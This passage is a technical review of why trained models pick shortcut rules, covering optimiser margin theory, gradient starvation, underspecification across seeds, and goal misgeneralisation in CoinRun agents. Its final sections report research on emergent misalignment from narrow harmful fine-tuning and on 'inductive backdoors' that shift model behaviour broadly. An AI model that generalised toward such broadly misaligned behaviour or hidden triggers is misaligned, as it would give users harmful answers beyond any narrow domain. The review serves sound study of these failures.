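Batch size can also change which separator an optimiser approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam without ε, processing one example at a time, converges to the ordinary max-margin separator. On other datasets, this version of Adam maximises a margin whose definition depends on the data. The paper also proves that Signum, a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, maximises the max-norm margin at every batch size.

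Muon, an optimiser that has attracted attention for training large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but stretches them all equally. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows that this version maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Practical Muon approximates the replacement with five rounds of a polynomial formula and adds a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁷ when it rescales the gradient. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that these two changes lead Muon to the same max-margin separator as gradient descent, because, as with Adam, the gradients eventually become small compared with the constant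 and the steps become proportional to the gradient.

Removing the constant doesn't restore the ideal spectral limit. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the only training input is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and ideal Muon 1 to 1. One round of a simpler, cubic formula with no constant gives a ratio of about 1.57, which maximises neither method's margin. Letting the number of rounds grow logarithmically during training recovers the spectral limit, but for the formula used in practice the constant must also shrink with the gradient.

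The proof for practical Muon restricts the learning rate. For logistic loss without momentum, with the default constant, five rounds and inputs of length at most 1, the learning rate must be below about one billionth. The condition for exponential loss is milder. The theorem also gives only the limit, not how long Muon takes to get near it, so it doesn't establish which separator a Muon run of ordinary length is closest to.

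## Simplicity bias in neural networks

The margin theorems establish less for deep networks than for linear models. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2020) study networks in which multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. (A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.) Their theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on exponential or logistic loss. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit. Any direction they settle into is that of a *stationary point* of the margin problem, which is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. No small change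 to the weights gives a first-order improvement at such a point, but weights farther away may have a much larger margin.

A very small network shows how much this matters. Let the shape feature equal *y* and the background feature equal 3*y*, and let each feature pass through its own chain of three weights. If the weights in a chain start equal, they stay equal. Let *p* be each shape weight and *q* each background weight. Every training picture then scores *p*³ + 3*q*³.

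1. If the loss pulls the score upwards with strength *g*, each shape weight grows at the rate *gp*² and each background weight at the rate 3*gq*².
2. So 1/*p* falls at the rate *g*, and 1/*q* at the rate 3*g*.
3. The weight whose reciprocal reaches zero first grows without limit, while the other stops at a finite value.

Shape therefore dominates if *p* starts more than three times as large as *q*. From *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, the background weights level off at 0.4 while the shape weights keep growing. Once the herds trade places, a model frozen late enough in this training classifies every picture correctly. From *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, the background weights grow without limit, and the frozen model gets every picture wrong. Both directions are stationary points, although the background's margin is three times as large. A linear model trained on the same pictures would approach the direction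 (1, 3) from any starting weights.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that extensions of this theory to other optimisers leave the same gap, since the stationary points may not be unique. It adds that the theory doesn't connect the margin to the kind of features a network learns. Most work on that question has studied the course of training instead of its limit.

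### Several meanings of "simple"

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient training to produce networks that rely on simple features even when more complex ones would fit as well or better. Shah and colleagues drew attention to it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one test, they joined handwritten digits to small photographs so that either half of the image was enough to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and their accuracy fell to chance when the digits no longer matched the labels.

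Researchers measure simplicity in different ways. Shah and colleagues counted the straight pieces that a boundary needs to separate the classes. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) lists this among several earlier measures, including the amount of noise on each feature, but uses the time gradient training takes to learn a feature. Li and colleagues focus on the features that account for most of the variation in the raw data. In their version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, the intended rule separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour is the shortcut. Colour accounts for 25% of the variance in the pixels, compared with 17% for the digit class. Solomonoff induction uses the length of the shortest program.

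These measures often rank the same rules differently. The parity rule, which checks whether ten bits contain an odd number of ones, takes one sentence to state. But as a polynomial it has degree ten, and the time gradient training needs to learn parity grows exponentially with the degree. Qiu and colleagues contrast it with a "staircase" rule, the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and so on. A staircase of the same degree takes only polynomial time, because each term a network learns helps it learn the next. A weighted vote with a thousand arbitrary weights is linear, but its description is long. "Networks prefer simple rules" is therefore several claims, depending on the measure. If "simple" means "quickly learned when alone", it is close to a tautology that a network learns the simpler feature first. It is less obvious how the simpler feature affects the other one when both are present.

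### Gradient starvation

Under logistic loss, an example with score *m* contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e*ᵐ*), which is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.0067 at a score of 5. Suppose the background and the shape never conflict in the training pictures, and a network has so far learned only the background, which gives every picture a score of 5. The gradient for learning the shape is then about 75 times smaller than it was at the start, even though the shape is just as informative. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*.

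Conflicting examples prevent starvation from being total, but it is still severe when they are rare. Suppose a share λ of the pictures conflict, and the background gives ordinary pictures a score of *m* and conflicting ones −*m*. Shape is right for both kinds, so both pull towards it, with a total strength of (1 − λ)/(1 + e*ᵐ*) + λ/(1 + e^(−*m*)). For the background, the two terms pull in opposite directions and balance when *m* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). The pull towards shape is then 2λ(1 − λ). With 10% conflicting pictures this is 0.18, more than a third of its initial strength. With 0.1% it is 0.002.

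In this calculation, shape is as easy to use as background. When the core feature is harder to compute, it also has less influence on training at the start.

### A linear shortcut and an XOR rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves what happens in such a case for a nonlinear network. Each input has *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, −*x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither coordinate predicts the label by itself. The third coordinate, *x*₃, is spurious and equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The remaining coordinates are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts from small random weights. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on logistic loss trains both layers, with a fresh batch at every step.

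XOR is harder to learn at first because a ReLU unit is linear except at the point where it switches on, and a linear function of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is uncorrelated with XOR. Only inputs on which these two coordinates decide whether the unit switches on contribute to learning XOR, a restriction that doesn't apply to the spurious coordinate. With small random weights, such inputs are a fraction of order 1/√*d* of the total.

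The proof follows the weights through three phases.

1. In a very short opening phase, every unit's weight on *x*₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that all units push the answer towards *x*₃.
2. The weights on *x*₃ then grow exponentially. The XOR component grows at a similar rate, but its additive head start is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, up to logarithmic terms. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is *x*₃ on almost every input.
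3. The last phase takes up most of the training. Ordinary examples have scores close to some value γ, and conflicting ones close to −γ. As γ rises, the growth of the spurious weights slows down, and a factor of e^(−γ) suppresses the growth of the XOR component.

Training lasts for a number of steps of order ln *d* divided by the learning rate, which is enough to learn XOR without the spurious coordinate *x*₃. With *x*₃ present, the network follows that shortcut instead, even though XOR fits all the data and the network can represent it. With high probability, the trained network's accuracy is close to 100% on ordinary inputs and close to 0% on conflicting ones, and both approach these limits as *d* grows.

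The theorem requires λ, the share of conflicting examples, to be much smaller than 1/ln *d*, so λ must shrink to zero as the number of coordinates *d* grows. Only the last phase of the proof uses this condition. The spurious weights grow as long as e^(−γ) exceeds λ, and training ends when γ is about ln ln *d*, where e^(−γ) equals 1/ln *d*. If λ stays constant, the proof still covers the first two phases, and the network still learns the shortcut first. But γ then rises past the balance point in the starvation calculation, the spurious weights shrink again, and XOR is suppressed less.

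For constant λ there are simulations and a calculation for one idealised unit, but no theorem about the whole network. In simulations with 100 coordinates and ten units, the XOR component stayed suppressed at λ = 0.1, but several units learned it around step 500 when λ was large enough. The calculation starts with the spurious weight at its balance point and gives the time at which the XOR weight overtakes it. The last column below gives this time for an initial XOR weight of 0.001, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

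| Share of conflicting examples | Score at the balance point | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 571 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, these times correspond to about 370, 1,700 and 11,400 steps. In the idealised model, XOR always overtakes the shortcut eventually, however rare the conflicting examples are. The theorem itself describes the network after a particular number of steps and does not rule out later recovery. It shows that the number of steps that is enough to learn XOR alone is too small when the shortcut is present.

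### Lowest-degree fits

When training contains no conflicting examples, training longer adds no evidence for the intended rule. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe et al., 2023) identifies the function that some models learn in this case on inputs that training never includes.

Every function of inputs that are +1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of those inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Among all functions that match the training labels, the lowest-degree fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree. Ties are broken by the same sum at the next degree down, and so on.

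In the animal example, let *s* stand for shape and *b* for background. If training includes only cows on grass and camels on sand, *s* always equals *b*, so *αs* + (1 − *α*)*b* fits the training data for every *α*. None of these functions includes the product *sb*, and the sum of the squared coefficients is smallest at *α* = ½. The lowest-degree fit is therefore (*s* + *b*)/2, which is zero whenever shape and background conflict and so favors neither animal.

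Adding a cow on sand with the label "cow" to the training data leaves only the camel on grass missing. Every function that fits then has the form *s* + *c*(1 − *s*)(1 + *b*), because the second term is zero for the three kinds of picture in training. Multiplied out, it contains −*csb*, so the lowest-degree fit has *c* = 0 and is just *s*, the intended rule. The other yes-or-no rule that fits, "cow if either matches", has *c* = ½ and degree two. Both rules fit the data, and a preference for low degree selects the intended one.

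On the XOR data, it does the opposite. Suppose *x*₃ equals −*x*₁*x*₂ in every training example. Both expressions then fit the data, as does any mixture of them with weights that add up to 1. The lowest-degree fit is *x*₃ alone, which is wrong on every input where *x*₃ and −*x*₁*x*₂ differ.

The theorem covers random-feature models, in which the hidden layer is random and frozen, so training changes only the output weights. The target must depend on only a few inputs as the total number of inputs grows. Abbe and colleagues also prove a result for diagonal linear networks, which have a separate chain of weights for each feature, as in the example with *p* and *q*. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, they report experiments but no theorem. Some networks came close to the lowest-degree fit, while others kept some weight on higher-degree terms, for instance at larger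 learning rates.

This result comes closest so far to repairing step 3 of the argument under test, because it singles out one function from the version space instead of only bounding the errors. But the repair works only if the designers want the lowest-degree function. Designers who wanted "cow if either matches" would get the wrong rule from the same three kinds of picture. Any good reason to expect low-degree rules to be right would have to come from facts about the world rather than about training.

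### Core features that arrive late

Qiu and colleagues tested how networks learn a core feature of bit strings when a simpler feature is also present. In one setting, the core feature was the parity of ten bits and the spurious feature was the parity of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of training examples. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples throughout, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them.

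The spurious parity slowed learning of the core parity, and simpler spurious features caused longer delays. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning considerably. The strength of the correlation mattered little up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. Yet even when the features agreed in 99% of examples, the network eventually fitted the core rule perfectly. This agrees with the idealised XOR calculation and suggests that, in this setting, the shortcut mainly delays learning rather than changing the final rule. With a limited dataset, however, slower learning coincided with worse accuracy, so training longer can't always make up for the delay.

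The shortcut also stayed in the network after the core rule was complete. Some hidden units computed the core parity, and a separate group kept computing the spurious one. To measure this, Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Retraining it to predict the label improved robustness mainly by reducing the weights from the spurious units. The leftover units do no harm on bit strings, where a parity is always +1 or −1, but they might change the network's labels if the spurious feature became stronger after deployment.

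A network can also learn parts of the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, as it did when both were staircases. Some methods for removing shortcuts train a first model briefly and give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, on the assumption that the shortcut conflicts with the core feature in those examples. Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which such methods fail completely, because at no point early in training has the network learned only the shortcut.

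### Optimisers, step sizes and batches

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the choice of optimiser can determine how complex a boundary a network learns. In their synthetic data, one class is a round cloud of points on the left, and the other is two clouds on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the left-hand cloud, though a vertical line separates the classes fairly well. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights, and the theorem assumes unlimited data.

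Under gradient flow, every unit ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, and the boundary is a vertical line. Under sign gradient descent, which is Adam without its running averages, the units for the right-hand class turn diagonally upwards or downwards, and the boundary bends. As with Adam in the linear case, a weak feature gets steps as large as a strong feature does. Under further conditions on the clouds, the bent boundary has a lower error than the straight one.

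The theorem uses a linear loss, so an example's influence on the gradient doesn't shrink as its score rises. Gradient starvation therefore can't explain why gradient flow ignores the vertical direction here, and simplicity bias must have more than one cause.

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent on six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations, including photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, celebrity faces and online comments. Adam did better on the reported test measures. They don't recommend Adam in every case, and acknowledge that a bias towards simple features can help on data from the training distribution. Richer features also aren't necessarily the intended ones, as the linear example with two weak background features showed.

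The size of the training steps, set by the learning rate, also matters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at different learning rates on synthetic patterns, altered digits and small photographs, and natural images of birds and faces. In most experiments, they trained until the network classified every training example correctly. Larger learning rates, up to the point where training broke down, gave higher accuracy on test data that lacked the training data's spurious correlation.

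The explanation starts from a stage at which the network still follows the shortcut. Large steps quickly increase the network's weights and therefore its scores, so it becomes confidently wrong about conflicting examples. One proposition describes how this changes the loss. Suppose 2.5% of examples conflict, as in two of the paper's digit datasets, and the shortcut gives scores of *m* and −*m*. At *m* = 1, conflicting examples contribute about 10% of the total logistic loss. At *m* = 5, they contribute 95%. Training then proceeds almost as if someone had given the conflicting examples extra weight, but nobody has to identify them.

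The proposition concerns only the loss at one moment, for a network that already follows the shortcut. It doesn't prove that the next steps will teach the core feature, since a network can also reduce the loss by memorising the conflicting examples one by one. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that networks trained with small steps memorise them in this way. In support, they found that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples during training. They say their account is far from a complete explanation.

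Small batches add another kind of disturbance, because each step follows the gradient of a random handful of examples. Li and colleagues analyse this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Each training example is a player that trains either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random. With full-batch training, the payoffs depend on the whole population, and under the theorem's conditions the shortcut strategy takes over in the long run. With random mini-batches, examples that use the core strategy sometimes land in the same batch, where they get high payoffs, and the core strategy takes over. Another theorem links more noise in optimisation to less reliance on the shortcut. It also links more noise in the data,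 beyond a certain level, to greater reliance on the shortcut.

These theorems are about the game and assume that two separate subnetworks already exist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the random grouping in the model only approximates real mini-batches. Some evidence suggests that such subnetworks do exist. In a network trained on Colored MNIST, retraining the last layer for each feature separately, with a penalty on large weights, left only four of 32 units in use, three for the digit and one for colour.

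The evidence that small batches favour the core feature is weaker. On the same kind of data, where colour matches the label in 90% of images, full-batch training reached 97.10% test accuracy and batches of 128 reached 98.06%. The test images came from the training distribution, so colour conflicts with the label in about 10% of them. Even if all the errors fell on those images, the full-batch network got at least 71% of them right, far more than a network relying only on colour would. The difference of one percentage point could also come partly from images where colour matches the label.

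The XOR theorem is consistent with all of this because it assumes batches large enough to average out nearly all the sampling noise. It doesn't establish whether much noisier training would learn XOR sooner.

### Imbalance that helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report experiments in which balancing the data made results worse, although it would seem to be the cure if rare conflicting examples cause starvation. They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the label and shortcut agree, and tested each network on 2,048 sequences in which the two always disagree. The table gives the share of 30 runs that got every test sequence right at some point in training.

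| Shortcut agrees with the label in | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the success of the larger network to the same shrinking gradients that cause starvation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the 90% of examples that agree with it have almost no loss. The conflicting 10% then dominate the gradient, by a factor of about 17 on average at the end of training in the two-layer networks. This gradient can train a second mechanism if the network has the capacity for one. In the one-layer network, the conflicting examples also dominated, by a factor of about nine, but the shortcut remained. The measurements fit this explanation, but Chou and Hoang haven't yet tested it by intervening on the gradients.

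At 50% agreement, the largest number doesn't predict the label, so a shortcut can't explain the larger network's failure. The network didn't find the parity rule in 16,384 examples. The imbalance may have helped by giving the network a partial solution to build on, rather than by leading it to learn the core feature instead of a shortcut it would have learned from balanced data. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, which makes the sum easier to learn, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at 50% agreement.

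The benefit of a second layer is less general than that of imbalance. In a three-label version of the task, the label is the sum modulo 3 and the shortcut is the largest number modulo 3. On this version, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs in its best setting, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%.

With a stronger penalty on large weights and 90% agreement, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks classified every test sequence correctly at some point, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

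## Experiments on models that train equally well and generalise differently

Chou and Hoang could tell the parity rule from the shortcut because they tested their networks on sequences where the two always give different answers. They would have learned much less from testing on more sequences like the training ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently after the data distribution shifts.

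They distinguish underspecification from cases like the foggy photographs, where all well-trained models should follow the background and fail in the same way once the herds trade places. In clear weather, the choice of rule may depend on accidents such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. One way to test this is to train the same model many times, changing only the seed, and compare the spread of scores before and after a shift.

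### One procedure, a hundred models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, an early language model, 100 times on MNLI. This is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

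A common shortcut on this task is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. HANS, a test set that McCoy and others had built earlier, includes pairs for which that answer is wrong. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it.

On held-back MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Over the whole category of pairs in which word overlap misleads, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so a model at 0% is clearly following word overlap, but 66% is weak evidence that a model understands syntax. The runs learned different rules,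 and their MNLI scores didn't reveal this, but the experiment doesn't establish that any of them learned the intended rule.

The runs also seem to reach different solutions, not just noisy versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that do better on HANS lie in separate loss basins from those that do worse, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

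D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pre-training seed. They pre-trained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times. On a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and had almost no relation to accuracy. Accurate models can therefore largely do without the stereotype as a shortcut, and whether a model picks it up depends partly on the pre-training seed.

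The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on the much bigger JFT-300M set. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
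|---|---|---|
| Held-back ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

More data and a larger network raised accuracy on every row but didn't remove the spread. Two BiT copies disagreed on about 6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 25% of ObjectNet pictures. Some of that gap exists because ObjectNet is harder, and models that make more errors can disagree more often. The spread may understate the problem for BiT, because all 30 copies started from the same pre-trained weights.

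Comparing seeds can't detect a shortcut that every run learns. If all 100 BERT models had relied on word overlap, their HANS scores would all have been bad, with almost no spread, even though the training data would still have been compatible with other rules.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Training rewarded the agents only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. In tests with the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, and they did so consistently across seeds.

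Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent stays competent after the shift but appears to pursue a different goal. Their formal definition requires a low test reward and behaviour that is more probable from an agent pursuing a goal than from a policy that nobody has optimised. They computed these probabilities in a small grid world. A policy that walked to the goal's old position counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a policy that had only memorised a path, and got lost when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

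In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since coins often lie in the agent's way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% could be misread as showing that the agent was pursuing the coin a bit more than half the time.

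The description "it runs to the end of the level" fits more than one rule. The levels end at a wall, so the agent might have learned to move right or to move to the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one system had learned different shortcuts from the same levels, and the first test with moved coins couldn't have revealed this. Such tests can distinguish the rules that researchers thought to compare, but not rules that agree on the test levels.

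Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalisation, and doing so in more levels improved it further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. So these agents could learn the intended rule from fairly little evidence.

The remedy was less effective in a maze. Agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is hard to call this an error, because the training mazes left open whether colour or shape mattered,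 and only the designers could decide that.

### Three rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. They chose the training strings so that two rules fit all of them. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. After training on at most 900,000 examples, every network classified at least 99% of held-back strings correctly. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule.

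| String | Where it can occur | Nesting | Counting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | valid | valid | valid |
| `(()(` | training | invalid | invalid | valid |
| `)))(` | training | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| `())(` | test only | invalid | valid | valid |
| `)()(` | test only | invalid | valid | invalid |

Most of the networks either accepted nearly all the test strings, as the counting rule does, or rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does. So some networks learned the nesting rule from data that the counting rule explains equally well, though no single-layer network did. With two or three layers, the result depended on the seed and the settings. A penalty on large weights favoured nesting in two-layer networks but counting in three-layer ones, which makes it hard to claim that such penalties favour a single "simpler" rule.

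A third, smaller cluster judged the test strings by their first symbol alone. This rule is outside the version space because it misclassifies half of the invalid training strings, and the networks in this cluster did not use it on training strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these networks kept a circuit from early in training and learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. A trained network can fit the training data by one method and treat new inputs by another, and an experimenter who lists the rules that fit the data and checks which one the network follows would miss this.

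They ran a similar test on English, in which models had to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. The training sentences were consistent with both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the one in the main clause. All 79 models were perfect on the training distribution, but they again split between the two rules.

### Narrow fine-tuning, broad effects

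The researchers created the ambiguity in these experiments deliberately. It often arises unintentionally with large language models because people fine-tune them on narrow data and then use them for many other tasks.

A chatbot fine-tuned on medical questions with harmful answers could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, or to give bad answers to every question. Both rules fit all the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning can make models misbehave broadly, an effect now known by the paper's title. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this effect.

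Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if training penalises KL divergence from the original model in domains other than the narrow one. KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities move from the original model's. The research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that, in the medical case, the resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general non-medical questions. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood small disturbances better.

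The lower loss means that the two rules weren't exactly tied, unlike those in the bracket task. It slightly favoured the broad rule, in addition to whatever bias the optimiser has. One reader, commenting on the research update, suggests that a conditional rule is harder to learn because the model has to connect its behaviour to a feature of the question, while a change of personality applies to every question. That sounds plausible to me as learning theory, but it is a conjecture.

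The penalty amounts to extra data specifying how the model should behave outside medicine, much as a training image of a cow on sand specifies how a classifier should behave when shape and background conflict. Someone has to know in advance that behaviour outside medicine should stay the same. Tests on general questions also can't establish how these models would behave in a domain that neither the penalty nor the tests covered.

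An unintended rule can be surprising without being harmful. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on topics unrelated to birds, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would" both fit the fine-tuning data. In their post about the work, the researchers offer an explanation but caution that explaining such a result afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new narrow dataset.

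It is harder to measure how often the broad rule appears here than for brackets, because no exact rule defines a misaligned answer. Researchers usually use another language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows the common convention of counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes gibberish. An answer that scores 31 for alignment doesn't count, so a small shift in the rating model's scores can change the reported rate.

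Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, object that such rates also depend on a small set of questions and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models before and after fine-tuning, using 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles across the eight kinds. "The broad rule" therefore covers several rules that a single percentage cannot separate, and percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

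*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that the effect was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in response length. When the responses were matched in length and their meaning was preserved, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This sensitivity seems at odds with the claim by Soligo and colleagues that emergent misalignment is robust, which they supported with new datasets that produce it more consistently. Both may be right, because an effect can appear reliably on well-chosen datasets and still depend on features of them that nobody meant to vary. Response length is a possible shortcut that a researcher reading for content could easily overlook.

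### Longer reasoning during training

Other work varies how much a model can compute before it answers. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, claim that longer reasoning during training can keep improving accuracy under distribution shift even when accuracy on the training distribution has stopped improving. They study training that rewards only the final answer, so the model has to find its own intermediate steps.

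One experiment used looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The task was to follow a chain of four jumps backwards through a sequence of symbols. Training used only sequences where the positions visited added up to an even number, and those with an odd sum were kept for the test. Accuracy on even-sum sequences was close to 100% with about two loops, while accuracy on odd-sum sequences rose much more slowly and kept rising up to about 44 loops.

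The other experiment used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on finding the roots of polynomials. The test after the shift was mixed arithmetic. Xue and colleagues varied the limit on how many tokens the model could write for each training problem. They counted a test problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right. Accuracy on polynomials peaked at a limit of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while accuracy on arithmetic rose steadily up to 4,096. The pattern was the same when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so it wasn't just caused by some models reaching their token limit.

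At limits of 128 and 256 tokens, rewards began to rise almost exactly when the responses suddenly became shorter. The models had learned to answer with little intermediate working, which was good enough for polynomials and fits the idea of a shortcut. Because the original model could already reason step by step, it is unclear how much of the difference on arithmetic is a gain from training with long limits and how much is damage from training with short ones.

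Part of the theory starts from the same puzzle as the table of sixteen rules. For example, suppose a rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, but training covers only 0 and 1. If the learner can output any function on these three numbers, three functions fit the training data, one for each possible answer to 2. Suppose instead that the learner must choose a function *f* and apply it *k* times.

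- With *k* = 4, only the intended rule fits. The rival that sends 2 to 1 would have to swap 1 and 2, and no function does that after four applications, because a swap repeated four times changes nothing. The rival that leaves 2 alone merges 1 and 2, which repeated application can't produce here either.
- With *k* = 5, both the intended rule and the swapping rival fit.
- With *k* = 3, only the swapping rival fits, because going round a cycle of three in three equal steps brings every number back to where it started.

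So changing the number of repetitions changes the hypothesis class, and can remove the intended rule as well as the shortcut. Xue and colleagues prove that for suitable larger cycles, most values of *k* leave only the intended rule. With a cycle of 2,311 numbers and one held out, this is true of at least three quarters of all values from 2,310 upwards.

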